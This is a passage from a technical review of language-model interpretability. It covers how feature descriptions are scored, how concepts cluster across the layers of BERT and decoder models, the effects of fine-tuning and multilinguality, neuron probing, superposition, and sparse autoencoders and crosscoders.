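the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations $\hat{a}_n$ and the real ones $a_n$. In OpenAI's study, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or higher. A low score is hard to interpret because the description may be bad, the neuron may respond to several unrelated things, or the simulator may be poor at predicting numbers.

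Simulation is also expensive. In detection scoring, a judge model only has to decide whether each excerpt would activate the feature. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), a system from the research group EleutherAI that uses detection and open models reduced the cost by a factor of about 150. In a variant called fuzzing, the judge sees excerpts with particular tokens highlighted and decides whether those tokens activate the feature.

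Another approach tests a description by having a language model write new texts that fit it and others that don't. Researchers then run both groups through the model under study. If the description is right, the texts that fit should activate the feature more strongly. This method doesn't require a judge to predict activations, but the result depends on how varied the generated texts are.

People can also rate descriptions. Feldhus and Kopf note that this is less common in interpretability than in related fields, partly because it is expensive and partly because it is hard to say what a neuron with several functions does. Raters also often see only the excerpts with the highest activations, so they can't notice when a description fails on other texts.

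### Descriptions that are too broad

OpenAI's researchers had already noticed in 2023 that language models often write descriptions that are too general. For example, a model might describe a feature as "sports teams" instead of "ice-hockey teams" when it responds only to ice-hockey teams. Whether a test detects this problem depends on the texts it uses.

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "ice-hockey teams" | Predicted from "sports teams" |
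|---|---|---|---|
| Bruins | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Canucks | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| table | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| of | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yankees | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Lakers | 0 | 0 | 10 |

On the first four tokens, the correct description and the broad one lead to the same predictions, and both score 0.99. On all six tokens, the correct description still scores 0.99, but the broad one falls to 0.50. Random text contains few near misses like the baseball and basketball teams, so a test that uses only random inactive examples can give a broad description a high score.

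*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses this with harder negative examples. For each feature, it includes up to 50 excerpts in which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. *From Input to Output* (2026) scores descriptions on activation coverage and boundary rejection. As the names suggest, coverage should penalise descriptions that are too narrow, and rejection those that are too broad. The reported score is the harmonic mean of the two, but to pass, a description must reach 0.8 on both and meet two further criteria. A description with perfect coverage and a rejection score of 0.7 therefore fails, even though its harmonic mean is 0.82.

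### Beyond the strongest activations

A description based only on a feature's highest activations may be wrong about the rest. Feldhus and Kopf cite evidence that a feature can represent different concepts at different levels of activation. For example, if a feature's highest activations all occur on the names of hockey teams, but it activates moderately, and far more often, on anything Canadian, "ice-hockey teams" describes only a small part of what it responds to.

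Some recent work still takes this risk. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o receives each feature's highest-activating contexts and returns a description, a trigger type and a score in a single answer. The score therefore reflects how coherent the strongest examples look, and weaker activations can't lower it. The study checked GPT-4o's answers against human annotators, but agreement about the strongest examples would not show that the description holds for weaker ones. The study also drew the 100 features scored for each method from a pool already filtered for interpretability.

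*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* instead gives the describing model up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quartile of the nonzero activations. The active test examples also come from all four quartiles. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sorts documents into bins by their highest activation, with a separate bin for inactive documents, and draws examples from across the bins. The judge then predicts the bin for each of 50 documents. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and true bins, so a description has to distinguish strong activations from weak ones as well as active documents from inactive ones.

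Including weaker examples could make descriptions broader, because one sentence then has to fit more varied texts. Tests across the whole range of activations therefore also need near misses.

### Can the judge be trusted?

All of these automatic scores also depend on the judge. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new way to train sparse autoencoders, compared GPT-5-mini's judgments with those of people and found a match rate of 97.3% but a correlation of 0.74. A high match rate is easy to reach if most of the answers are the same, so the correlation is probably more informative. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-5-mini as the judge, its scores for each method correlated at 0.81 to 0.94 with GPT-5-mini's. But two models from the same company may make the same mistakes. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses models from two companies, Qwen and Mistral, and has each test the other's descriptions.

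Even an independent judge may score well without using the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines structural shortcuts in the test data that could make this possible. For example, if active excerpts always ended at the token that activates the feature, while inactive ones ended at random, a judge might tell them apart by their endings. A simple control would be to give the judge the description of an unrelated feature. The judge's AUROC should then fall to about 0.5, and any score well above that would come from the excerpts alone.

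## Which concepts form in which layers?

Dalvi et al. (2022) and Sajjad et al. (2022) clustered the word representations in every layer of BERT and several similar models, then matched the clusters to human-defined concepts. In the lowest layers, clusters often contained words that share letters or a dictionary meaning. Clusters based on grammar became common in the middle and upper layers. These results only partly fit the order of surface form first, then syntax, then meaning, because dictionary meaning already appears in the lowest layers. In a 2026 study of decoder models, clusters based on grammar or word form dominated the first half or more of the layers.

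### BERT from the first layer to the last

Dalvi and colleagues compared the layers using automatic matching with a 90% threshold. The table shows in which layers each kind of match was most common, and how many of the 1,000 clusters in the last layer had each kind. A cluster can match several kinds of category.

| Kind of category | Example | Layers with the most matches | Matches in the last layer |
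|---|---|---|---|
| Letter sequences | Words containing "ome" | Embedding layer | 2.0% |
| Suffixes | Words ending in "-ful" | Lower-middle | 0.5% |
| WordNet, a dictionary database | Food | Embedding and lower | 3.9% |
| LIWC, word lists from psychology | Words about causes | Embedding and lower | 1.5% |
| Parts of speech | Numbers | Middle and upper | 30% |
| Semantic tags | Months of the year | Middle and upper | 10% |
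| CCG tags | Words that need a noun phrase to their right | Middle and upper | 8.7% |
| Phrase chunks | Words that begin a noun phrase | Middle and upper | 6.3% |
| Casing | Capitalised words | Upper | 23% |
| Position | First word of a sentence | Last few | 3.5% |

The clusters based on letter sequences come from the tokenizer. If it splits two words into pieces and they share a piece, their averaged vectors are already similar before the first layer, even if the shared piece has no meaning. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that suffix clusters last through more layers than other letter-sequence clusters because suffixes do have meaning. For example, "-ful" turns a noun into an adjective.

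Although casing is a surface property, few clusters in the lower layers match a casing pattern, and matches become more common with depth. This is because capitalised words are often names. In the seven models that Sajjad and colleagues examined, more than 98% of the clusters that matched a casing pattern consisted of named entities. These clusters probably formed because of what the words refer to rather than because they are capitalised.

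The first-word clusters are harder to explain. BERT adds a position vector to every token in the embedding layer, but no cluster in that layer was based on being the first word. There, differences between words probably outweigh differences between positions. A probe might still have recovered the position from the same vectors.

The layer-by-layer curves plot each kind of match as a fraction of its own maximum. They show where suffix clusters, for example, are most common, but a peak of a few dozen clusters looks as high as a peak of 300.

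### Seven models compared

Sajjad and colleagues found similar trends in most of their seven 12-layer models. Matches with letter sequences, suffixes, WordNet and LIWC peaked in the first layers, while matches with grammatical categories and semantic tags peaked around layers 8 to 10. Towards the last layer, matches with grammatical categories fell sharply in XLNet and multilingual BERT (mBERT) but much less in BERT, which agrees with the probing results on XLNet. The curves across layers had much the same shapes for a new sample of words that occurred only two to ten times.

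ALBERT was the exception. Its curves were much flatter, and its last layers still contained clusters of every kind. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, while the other models learn separate weights for each. This suggests that layers need their own weights to specialise strongly, although ALBERT also differs from the other models in other ways.

The models also differed in how many of their clusters matched anything. The table gives averages over all layers. The third column shows the result after merging detailed part-of-speech and semantic tags into broader ones.

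| Model | Clusters that match any category | With broader tags | Clusters that match a detailed part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R (multilingual) | 72.4% | 81.0% | 24% |
| mBERT (multilingual) | 66.0% | 77.7% | 26% |
| ALBERT | 51.6% | 64.0% | 17% |
| BERT, uncased | 50.4% | 63.6% | 16% |
| RoBERTa | 50.1% | 62.9% | 18% |
| BERT, cased | 47.2% | 61.5% | 13% |
| XLNet | 43.6% | 55.3% | 17% |

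The 13% for cased BERT is much lower than the 30% that Dalvi and colleagues reported, partly because the 13% includes the lower layers, where such matches are rare. The two studies also selected words differently.

The multilingual models lead largely because of their tokenizers, whose vocabularies have to cover many languages. These tokenizers split English words into more pieces, and the models form more clusters around those pieces. Suffixes accounted for 25% of clusters in XLM-R but only 1% in cased BERT, and letter sequences in general reached 48%. Sajjad and colleagues also suggest that harder training makes a model learn more about language. The part-of-speech results are consistent with this, since splitting words into more pieces doesn't obviously help a model separate nouns from verbs. But the overall percentage is a poor measure of linguistic knowledge, because a meaningless sequence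 of letters counts as much as a part of speech. XLNet has the lowest percentage but outperforms BERT on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks.

Models of program code also group words by spelling first. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* reports that many clusters from the early layers group words that share a surface form, such as variable names that end in "1" ("tab1" and "sum1").

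### The meaning of a word and its meaning in context

WordNet and LIWC, which group words by meaning, match the lowest layers best, which suggests that meaning does not form last. In the lower layers of BERT, Dalvi and colleagues found clusters of words for family relations and for directions in space, and Sajjad and colleagues found clusters of words for religion and for parts of the face.

They attribute this to the lists ignoring context. For example, a list that puts "orange" under food does so even when the word describes a shirt. At the embedding layer, the vectors for the fruit and the colour differ only by position, so the two uses usually end up in the same cluster. A higher layer may move the colour into a cluster with "red" and "blue". This "orange" is still under food in the list, so the new cluster matches the list less well, even though the model now distinguishes the two uses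 better.

The upper layers may also give more weight to grammar and separate words that belong together by meaning. Either change could reduce the match with WordNet. Repeating the comparison with words that have only one meaning would help distinguish the two, since a change in meaning couldn't explain why those words move.

Semantic tags depend on context, and their matches peak in higher layers. However, this is weak evidence that meaning in context appears late, because the tags are only partly about meaning. They include tags for months and organisations, but also for the simple past, possessive pronouns and negation, so it is not surprising that their curves resemble those for parts of speech.

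Upper layers can still group words by meaning even though fewer of their clusters match WordNet categories. Annotators gave most clusters in BERT's last layer a semantic label, often one such as "baseball players" that is too narrow for WordNet's broad categories to capture. These results fit an account in which the lowest layers contain general word meanings and later layers add distinctions that depend on context.

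### Clusters that match nothing

Between 27.6% of clusters (XLM-R) and 56.4% (XLNet) matched no category. Dalvi and colleagues describe three kinds of unmatched cluster:

- Some combine existing categories, such as a cluster of singular and plural nouns for food and plants.
- Some have a clear meaning but no corresponding category, such as a cluster of compound words.
- Some make no sense to people.

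Broader tags explain some of the first kind. In cased BERT, they reduced the unmatched share from 52.8% to 38.5%, so about a quarter of the unmatched clusters found a match. Across the seven models, the proportion was between a fifth and a third. (The text of the paper puts the largest gain at 17 points, for uncased BERT. Its tables give 13.2 points for that model and a maximum of 14.3, for cased BERT.)

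Sajjad and colleagues also counted how many part-of-speech tags it takes to cover 90% of the words in a cluster. For cased BERT, 13% of all clusters needed one tag, 11% needed two and 14% needed three, for a total of 38%. They conclude that a combination of three categories can explain most clusters, but the total exceeds half only in mBERT (60%) and XLM-R (65%).

It is also unclear whether this count includes the unmatched clusters, so the result for broader tags is more reliable. For cased BERT, the figures for one to six tags add up to 47%, and 47.2% of clusters had already matched some category. The two totals are within 2.5 points of each other in every model. This would be a strange coincidence if the count covered all clusters, so the count may cover only the matched ones. If so, it doesn't show how many unmatched clusters a combination of tags would explain.

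### Clusters in decoders

The models in these studies were all small, and most were encoders. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) instead studied decoders, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They clustered the vectors of 100,000 tokens from Wikipedia text separately at each layer. UMAP first compressed each vector to 50 numbers in a way meant to keep neighbours together. HDBSCAN then grouped tokens in dense regions of at least 50 tokens and left the rest unclustered.

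This method doesn't require researchers to choose the number of clusters, and a token can belong to several clusters to different degrees. However, only about 65% of tokens belonged to any cluster in the early layers, and about 40% in the later ones, so the results for later layers describe less than half of the text.

A language model, Mistral Small, then classified each cluster as semantic, syntactic, mixed or unclear. It was given the cluster's most frequent tokens, four contexts and the most frequent next-token predictions, but not the layer number, so it couldn't base its labels on common claims about early and late layers.

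| Model | Clusters in all layers | Semantic | Syntactic | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9,398 | 45.7% | 45.1% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11,496 | 39.8% | 53.2% | 7.0% |

The share of syntactic clusters stayed fairly high through the first half of Llama's layers and the first two-thirds of Qwen's, then fell as the share of mixed clusters rose. Specht and colleagues consider this partly consistent with the probing studies of BERT. The later layers seem to combine grammar and meaning more often, and purely semantic clusters don't simply replace the syntactic ones.

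These labels can't show whether surface form comes before syntax, because the classifier's instructions defined "syntactic" to include word form, punctuation, formatting, pieces of words and position in the sentence. A cluster of words that share a suffix would get the same label as a cluster of past-tense verbs. Some of the early "syntactic" clusters may be like the letter-sequence clusters in BERT.

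Dictionary meanings are also visible in decoders. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) applied K-means to embeddings from nearly 30 models, most of them decoders, and the clusters matched human word categories well above chance. For whole sentences, *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) found meaning most clearly in the central layers and syntax across a wider range of layers.

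Clusters in later layers are also more often related to the predicted next token. The classifier judged whether the current token and its context, the predicted next tokens, or both explained each cluster. It chose both for 6.6% of clusters in Llama and 3.7% in Qwen, and these clusters became more common towards the final layers. It attributed no cluster to the predictions alone. These results may understate the increase across layers, because the predictions came from the end of the model and the classifier's instructions described them as auxiliary evidence.

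### What fine-tuning changes

Durrani and colleagues compared the clusters in BERT, XLM-R and ALBERT before and after fine-tuning. One fine-tuning task was to classify sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank as positive or negative. They used the same text for both versions of each model, with a threshold of 95%.

After fine-tuning, the lower layers kept many of their original clusters, but the overlap shrank with depth and disappeared near the top. Even at the embedding layer, only 52% of clusters matched in BERT, 46% in XLM-R and 38% in ALBERT. Some of this loss may come from the hierarchical clustering itself, since small changes in the vectors can change which groups it merges. Comparing two versions of the model fine-tuned on the same task would show how much of the loss comes from the method.

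Fine-tuning for sentiment also reduced the share of clusters that matched grammatical and semantic tags:

| Model | Semantic tags | Phrase chunks | CCG tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 23.5% → 17.0% | 27.3% → 21.4% | 20.6% → 15.1% |
| XLM-R | 22.6% → 18.0% | 22.1% → 19.9% | 17.9% → 15.2% |
| ALBERT | 27.3% → 5.3% | 32.6% → 8.2% | 25.6% → 4.1% |

The losses were concentrated in the upper layers. In the last layers of BERT, fewer than 5% of clusters still matched a part of speech. When Durrani and colleagues instead fine-tuned BERT to predict parts of speech, the maximum share of matching clusters rose from 23% to about 84%. The upper layers therefore adapt to the task. ALBERT probably changed most because changing its upper layers also changes the lower ones.

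The figures before fine-tuning also show that the share of clusters matching a given kind of concept depends heavily on the text. Phrase chunks matched 27.3% of BERT's clusters here, but no more than 7% in any model that Sajjad and colleagues tested on news, even though their threshold was less strict. Comparisons between layers are therefore safer than claims about how many concepts of a given kind a model has.

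New clusters formed around the task, and in the top layers some contained only words from positive sentences or only words from negative ones. ALBERT had these from layer 3 onwards. Such clusters did not appear when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, perhaps because that judgment depends less on individual words.

Durrani and colleagues tested whether these words influence predictions by putting single words from the most effective clusters in front of test sentences. Words from negative clusters in the last three layers changed 41% to 44% of BERT's positive predictions to negative, and 69% to 77% of ALBERT's. For hate speech, words from toxic clusters changed up to 91.5% of ALBERT's non-toxic predictions to toxic. Some of those changes may be correct, because some of the words are slurs, and putting a slur in front of a harmless sentence may really make it toxic.

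Training a decoder to be an assistant seems to change its clusters less. Specht and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with three stages of Tulu 3, a series of assistants built from it. They scored how similarly two models group the same pairs of tokens, with 1 for identical groupings, and the score stayed above 0.8 between all stages. The first stage, which trains the model on example answers, changed the clusters more than later training on preferences and verifiable rewards.

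The change extended below the top layers. Similarity dropped between layers 14 and 15, stayed lower until about layer 22, and dropped again at the last layer. These scores can't be compared directly with the percentages for BERT, but a smaller change would make sense because an assistant, unlike a sentiment classifier, still has to predict words.

### Concepts shared between languages

Mousi, Durrani and colleagues (2024) tested whether multilingual models form the same concepts in different languages in *Exploring Alignment in Shared Cross-lingual Spaces*. They used K-means to cluster representations from mBERT, XLM-R and mT5 (an encoder-decoder model), and measured in two ways how much the languages shared concepts.

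- For concept matching, they clustered each language separately. A German cluster matches an English one if at least 80% of its words have a translation there. Ten German colour words would match an English cluster that contains translations of eight of them.
- For concept overlap, they clustered the languages together. A cluster overlaps if each of two languages supplies at least 30% of its words.

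Concept matching between languages generally increased with depth. The lower layers had separate clusters for English words ending in "-ly" and German words ending in "-lich", while layer 12 had clusters that combined colour words from both languages. The highest match rate for German and English was 42%, in a version of mBERT fine-tuned to recognise named entities. Without fine-tuning, mT5 reached 20% in its encoder but less than 3% in its decoder. Mousi and colleagues suggest that the decoder's rate is lower because it has to focus on the details of the language it is producing.

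In the same decoder, concept overlap with English peaked at around 80% for French and 25% for Arabic. High overlap with so little matching suggests that many clusters that mix languages don't contain translations. Some group words by spelling, such as a cluster of German and English words that contain "olog". Grouping by spelling would also help to explain the low figure for Arabic, which has a different script. After fine-tuning for translation, overlap in the decoder fell below 20%, and below 5% in its last layers.

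Fine-tuning on French–English translation also increased concept matching between English and both German and Spanish, which were not in the fine-tuning data. BLEU scores (a measure of similarity to human translations) for German-to-English translation rose from almost zero to between 18.9 and 28.2. Shared concepts may have made this possible, but the training also taught the model to translate, so the two improvements could have a common cause.

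Specht and colleagues measured how much English and Mandarin share clusters in decoders. For each sentence, they calculated how its tokens were distributed over the clusters, then how much this distribution overlapped with that of the sentence's translation. As a control, they paired the English sentences with random Mandarin ones.

| Model | Shared with the translation | Shared with a random sentence | Layer with the largest difference (counting from 0) |
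|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.176 | 0.152 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.245 | 0.196 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.244 | 0.201 | 8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.286 | 0.247 | 10 |

Most of the sharing is unrelated to translation, with random pairs accounting for 82% of it in Qwen3-8B. The remainder is almost zero in GPT-2, whose training text was mostly English, and larger in the multilingual models. It peaks in the first quarter of the layers in the Llama and Qwen models, whereas concept matching in the encoders, which was measured differently, increased towards the upper layers. Many of the clusters behind the early peak have no label, so shared punctuation or sentence structure may explain part of that peak.

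Shared concept spaces also seem to form early in pretraining. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) found evidence of this by transferring vectors from one translation prompt to another in successive versions of EuroLLM, a multilingual decoder. How well a language aligned with these spaces depended on its share of the training data.

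## Can concepts be found in single neurons or learned directions?

Researchers have found some concepts in single neurons, and many more in small groups of neurons or in directions learned by a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. They look for the parts of a vector that carry a concept, whereas clustering compares whole vectors. The results depend on how they train the autoencoder, or the probe they use to rank neurons, so there is still no settled list of a model's concepts.

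### Ranking neurons with a probe

A common method starts with a linear probe for one concept, such as "past-tense verb".

1. Train the probe on all the neurons of a layer or model, with a penalty on large weights.
2. Rank the neurons by the absolute size of their weights.
3. Train new probes on only the top neurons, and keep the smallest set that gives nearly the same accuracy as the full probe.

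A neuron here is any single number in a layer's output. The usual penalty, ElasticNet, combines two terms:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_i \log p(t_i \mid h_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_j |w_j| + \lambda_2 \sum_j w_j^2,$$

where $t_i$ is the correct label for the vector $h_i$ and $w_j$ is the weight on neuron $j$. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on the pair. The sum of absolute weights (L1) is 1 however the probe divides them. The sum of squares (L2) is 1 if one neuron gets all the weight, but 0.5 if they share it equally. L2 therefore favours groups of similar neurons, while L1 favours a few specialised ones. ElasticNet is meant to find both, although Sajjad and colleagues note in their survey of neuron analysis that nobody had tested how well it handles groups.

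Dalvi and colleagues needed 19 neurons for one fine-grained category of names and 74 for the broader category "person". A narrow category may need fewer neurons because its members have more in common. But these numbers also depend on how much accuracy researchers are willing to lose in the third step.

Ranking neurons by their probe weights can place a neuron with large activations too low, because it needs only a small weight to have a large effect. Sajjad and colleagues recommend first rescaling all neurons to the same mean and variance. A deeper problem is that a probe can work equally well on a rotated copy of the vectors, in which each neuron is a mixture of the original ones, but the ranking would be completely different.

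Researchers can also match neurons to concepts without a probe. One method counts the sentences that both activate a neuron and contain a concept, then divides by the number that do at least one of these. If ten sentences activate a neuron, eight contain a concept, and six do both, the score is $6/(10+8-6) = 0.5$. The concept matched to a neuron depends on the text used. Researchers had identified a "horse racing" neuron from existing sentences, but when they generated new text to activate it, they found that it responded to racing in general.

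### Where the neurons are

The survey reports that neurons for word morphology are mostly in the lower and middle layers, and neurons for syntax mostly in higher ones. This agrees with the probing studies, as expected, since the neuron rankings also come from probes. But in GPT and RoBERTa, neurons for particular word senses were mostly in lower layers. Word sense is a semantic property, so this result fits less well with the probing studies than with the dictionary meanings that clustering found near the bottom of BERT.

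The number of neurons needed to represent a concept varies with the kind of concept and the model. In recurrent translation models, articles and months of the year depended on few neurons, while nouns and events were spread over many. Capturing a morphological or syntactic property took two neurons in fastText's static vectors and up to 35 in BERT for the same performance. BERT's linguistic neurons are spread over many layers, whereas XLNet's are concentrated in a few. After fine-tuning on GLUE tasks, the linguistic neurons moved to lower layers in XLNet and RoBERTa but stayed in the higher layers of BERT.

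Many neurons also duplicate one another. Sajjad and colleagues cite a study that grouped neurons with highly correlated activations and found that 85% of the neurons in pretrained models were redundant. For several tasks, fewer than 10% of the neurons were enough to keep more than 97% of the performance. A short list of top neurons may therefore leave out others that would have done equally well, possibly in other layers, so the list is weaker evidence that a concept is missing from a layer than that it is present in one.

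### Why one neuron can serve several concepts

Some neurons respond to several concepts, and researchers call them polysemantic. Shu and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that combines several neurons.

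An imaginary model with two neurons could represent three concepts this way:

- first name: $(1, 0)$
- first word of a sentence: $(-0.5, 0.87)$
- percentage: $(-0.5, -0.87)$

The first neuron has a non-zero value for all three concepts, so we can't name it after just one of them. But the concepts are easy to tell apart if only one is present. A first name with a strength of 2 has the vector $(2, 0)$. Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and setting negative values to zero leaves only "first name". This method works less well when concepts occur together. If the name is also the first word of the sentence, with a strength of 1, the vector is $(1.5, 0.87)$ and the dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the method misses the sentence position. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, directions can overlap much less, and most concepts are absent from any given token.

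A neuron's two functions can be two values of one concept, such as tense. The survey describes a "switch neuron" in a translation model whose activation is positive for present-tense verbs and negative for past-tense ones.

Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most apparent polysemanticity is of this more orderly kind. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped establish the idea of superposition. The best-known polysemantic neuron, from an image model, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. In language models, neurons seem to branch out from one concept into related ones during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

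In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a switch neuron has two. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable.

These percentages measure different things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports the 2023 result as 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%, counting only neurons for which a short description accounted for more than half of the variance in activation. Having one main function is a looser requirement. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), also warns against treating the two figures as a like-for-like improvement.

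Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons. The model has not changed since 2023, so the entire increase from 1.7% must come from better tools and a different criterion. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the criterion is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic.

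The 307,000 neurons are units inside GPT-2 XL's feed-forward networks. Most work on layers instead uses the layer's output, where many of these units add to the same few thousand numbers. Cammarata could therefore be right about the units even if individual numbers in the output mix several concepts.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns directions from a large collection of hidden representations, without labels. It has an encoder, which decides how strongly each dictionary feature is active, and a decoder, which uses these activations to rebuild the original vector. For a hidden representation $h$, Shu and colleagues give the basic version, here in slightly different notation, as

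$$a = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $a$ is the activation of one dictionary feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. There are many more features than dimensions in $h$, so the autoencoder could easily copy its input without finding anything interesting. Training therefore minimises

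$$\text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert a \rVert_1.$$

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the vector. The second adds up the activations, which encourages the autoencoder to use few features at a time. A larger $\alpha$ gives a sparser result but a worse reconstruction.

The three directions from the two-neuron model can serve as a tiny dictionary. Suppose the encoder and decoder both use them, the biases are zero, and $\alpha = 0.1$.

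| Word | $h$ | Activations | $\hat{h}$ | Squared error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name in mid-sentence | (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.20 |
| First name at the start of a sentence | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, 0 | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 | 0.90 |

For the second word, activations of 2, 1 and 0 would give a perfect reconstruction and a loss of only 0.30, but this encoder can't produce them. No feature activates for the information, even though the vector contains it. An inactive feature, like a failed probe, is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent.

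The penalty also makes activations too small. On the first word, lowering the activation from 2 to 1.95 adds 0.0025 to the squared error but saves 0.005 on the penalty. Several newer designs avoid this shrinkage:

- A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero, so it doesn't need the penalty.
- A JumpReLU autoencoder gives each feature a threshold $\theta$. It leaves values above the threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero: $\operatorname{JumpReLU}_\theta(u) = u$ if $u > \theta$, and 0 otherwise.
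- A gated autoencoder calculates separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is, and applies the penalty only to the first calculation.

The difference is easy to see with four encoder values.

| Rule | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| TopK, $k = 2$ | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| JumpReLU, $\theta = 0.5$ | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

TopK uses the same number of features for "the" as for a rare technical term, which may be too many for "the" or too few for the technical term. With JumpReLU, the number can vary from token to token.

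In late 2023, researchers trained autoencoders on small transformers, and in 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to excessive praise, such as "a generous and gracious man", and one in GPT-4 responds to statements that people have flaws. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such features, now lists autoencoders for open models such as Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3.

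### Several features but only one cluster

When a footballer's first name starts a sentence, clustering puts that token in just one group. In a sparse autoencoder, the same token could activate separate features for first names, football and the start of a sentence. Features also activate with different strengths, so a token can belong more to one concept than to another.

Learned dictionaries are useful for comparing layers because they can represent several features of a word at once. If BERT's upper layers add sentence position to a vector that already represents a first name, clustering may move the word from a group of names to a group of words that begin sentences, as if the name were no longer represented. A good dictionary would show the same name feature in both the lower and upper layers, and a new position feature in the upper one.

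However, features are harder to inspect because they have no list of members. A concept can also be split between several features, so researchers have to decide which ones to combine.

### Following a concept through the layers

An autoencoder trained on layer 8 has a different dictionary from one trained on layer 9, and the numbering of the features is arbitrary. To follow a concept across layers, researchers can match each feature to the one in the next layer with the most similar direction, usually measured by cosine similarity. This often makes sense because layers add to the residual stream and leave much of it unchanged. But a concept whose direction rotates between layers would seem to end in one layer and begin in another. Comparing which tokens activate the features would help catch such cases.

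A crosscoder, a design that Anthropic introduced in 2024, avoids the matching step. It reads from several layers at once and produces one shared set of activations, from which it rebuilds every layer separately:

$$a = \operatorname{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell} h_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{h}_\ell = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\, a + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}.$$

Each feature has one activation per token but a separate decoder direction for each layer. The length of that direction shows how much the feature contributes to that layer. A feature with lengths of 0, 0.2, 1.0 and 0.9 in four successive layers is weak in the second layer and strongest in the third.

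Counting concepts by layer can count the same concept more than once. If a feature for plural nouns persists through ten layers, ten separate dictionaries may each contain a copy. The total then depends more on how many layers concepts persist through than on how many concepts form in each layer. A crosscoder can represent the feature once and show where it starts, but it can also merge similar but distinct concepts from different layers.

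*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines working across layers with something closer to clustering. Its method, CLVQ-VAE, predicts the vectors of a higher layer from those of a lower one. In BERT, it predicts layer 12 from layer 8.

1. An encoder changes the lower-layer vector $x$ slightly, to $u = (1-\alpha)x + \alpha \operatorname{LN}(Wx + b)$. Here LN is layer normalization, and $\alpha$ can't exceed 0.5, which keeps at least half of the original vector in the mixture.
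2. The method replaces $u$ with a vector from a fixed-size codebook. Words that receive the same codebook vector form a concept.
3. A small transformer uses the codebook vectors to reconstruct the higher layer.

During training, the second step keeps more of the codebook in use by choosing at random among the five nearest codebook vectors, with probability proportional to $e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance. A vector at a squared distance of 1 is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one at a squared distance of 2.

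In the final step, the transformer also receives the encoder's output from before the replacement, so it can take details from that output instead of from the concepts. Garg and colleagues intend this because it lets the codebook represent broader concepts. However, it also means that a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the concepts capture what passes from one layer to the next.

To compare methods, they found the most influential word in each text, removed the direction of its concept from the vector for the whole text, and measured how far a probe's accuracy fell. (Removing a direction from the model's own computation is a stronger test, discussed in a later section.) These are the relative falls for film reviews, which the probe classified as positive or negative:

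| Model | Clustering | Codebook, one layer | SAE, one layer | SAE, across layers | CLVQ-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 28.6% | 92.8% | 74.7% | 50.3% | 93.2% |
| BERT | 6.0% | 7.6% | 10.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.1% | 11.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.8% | 29.6% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 30.0% |

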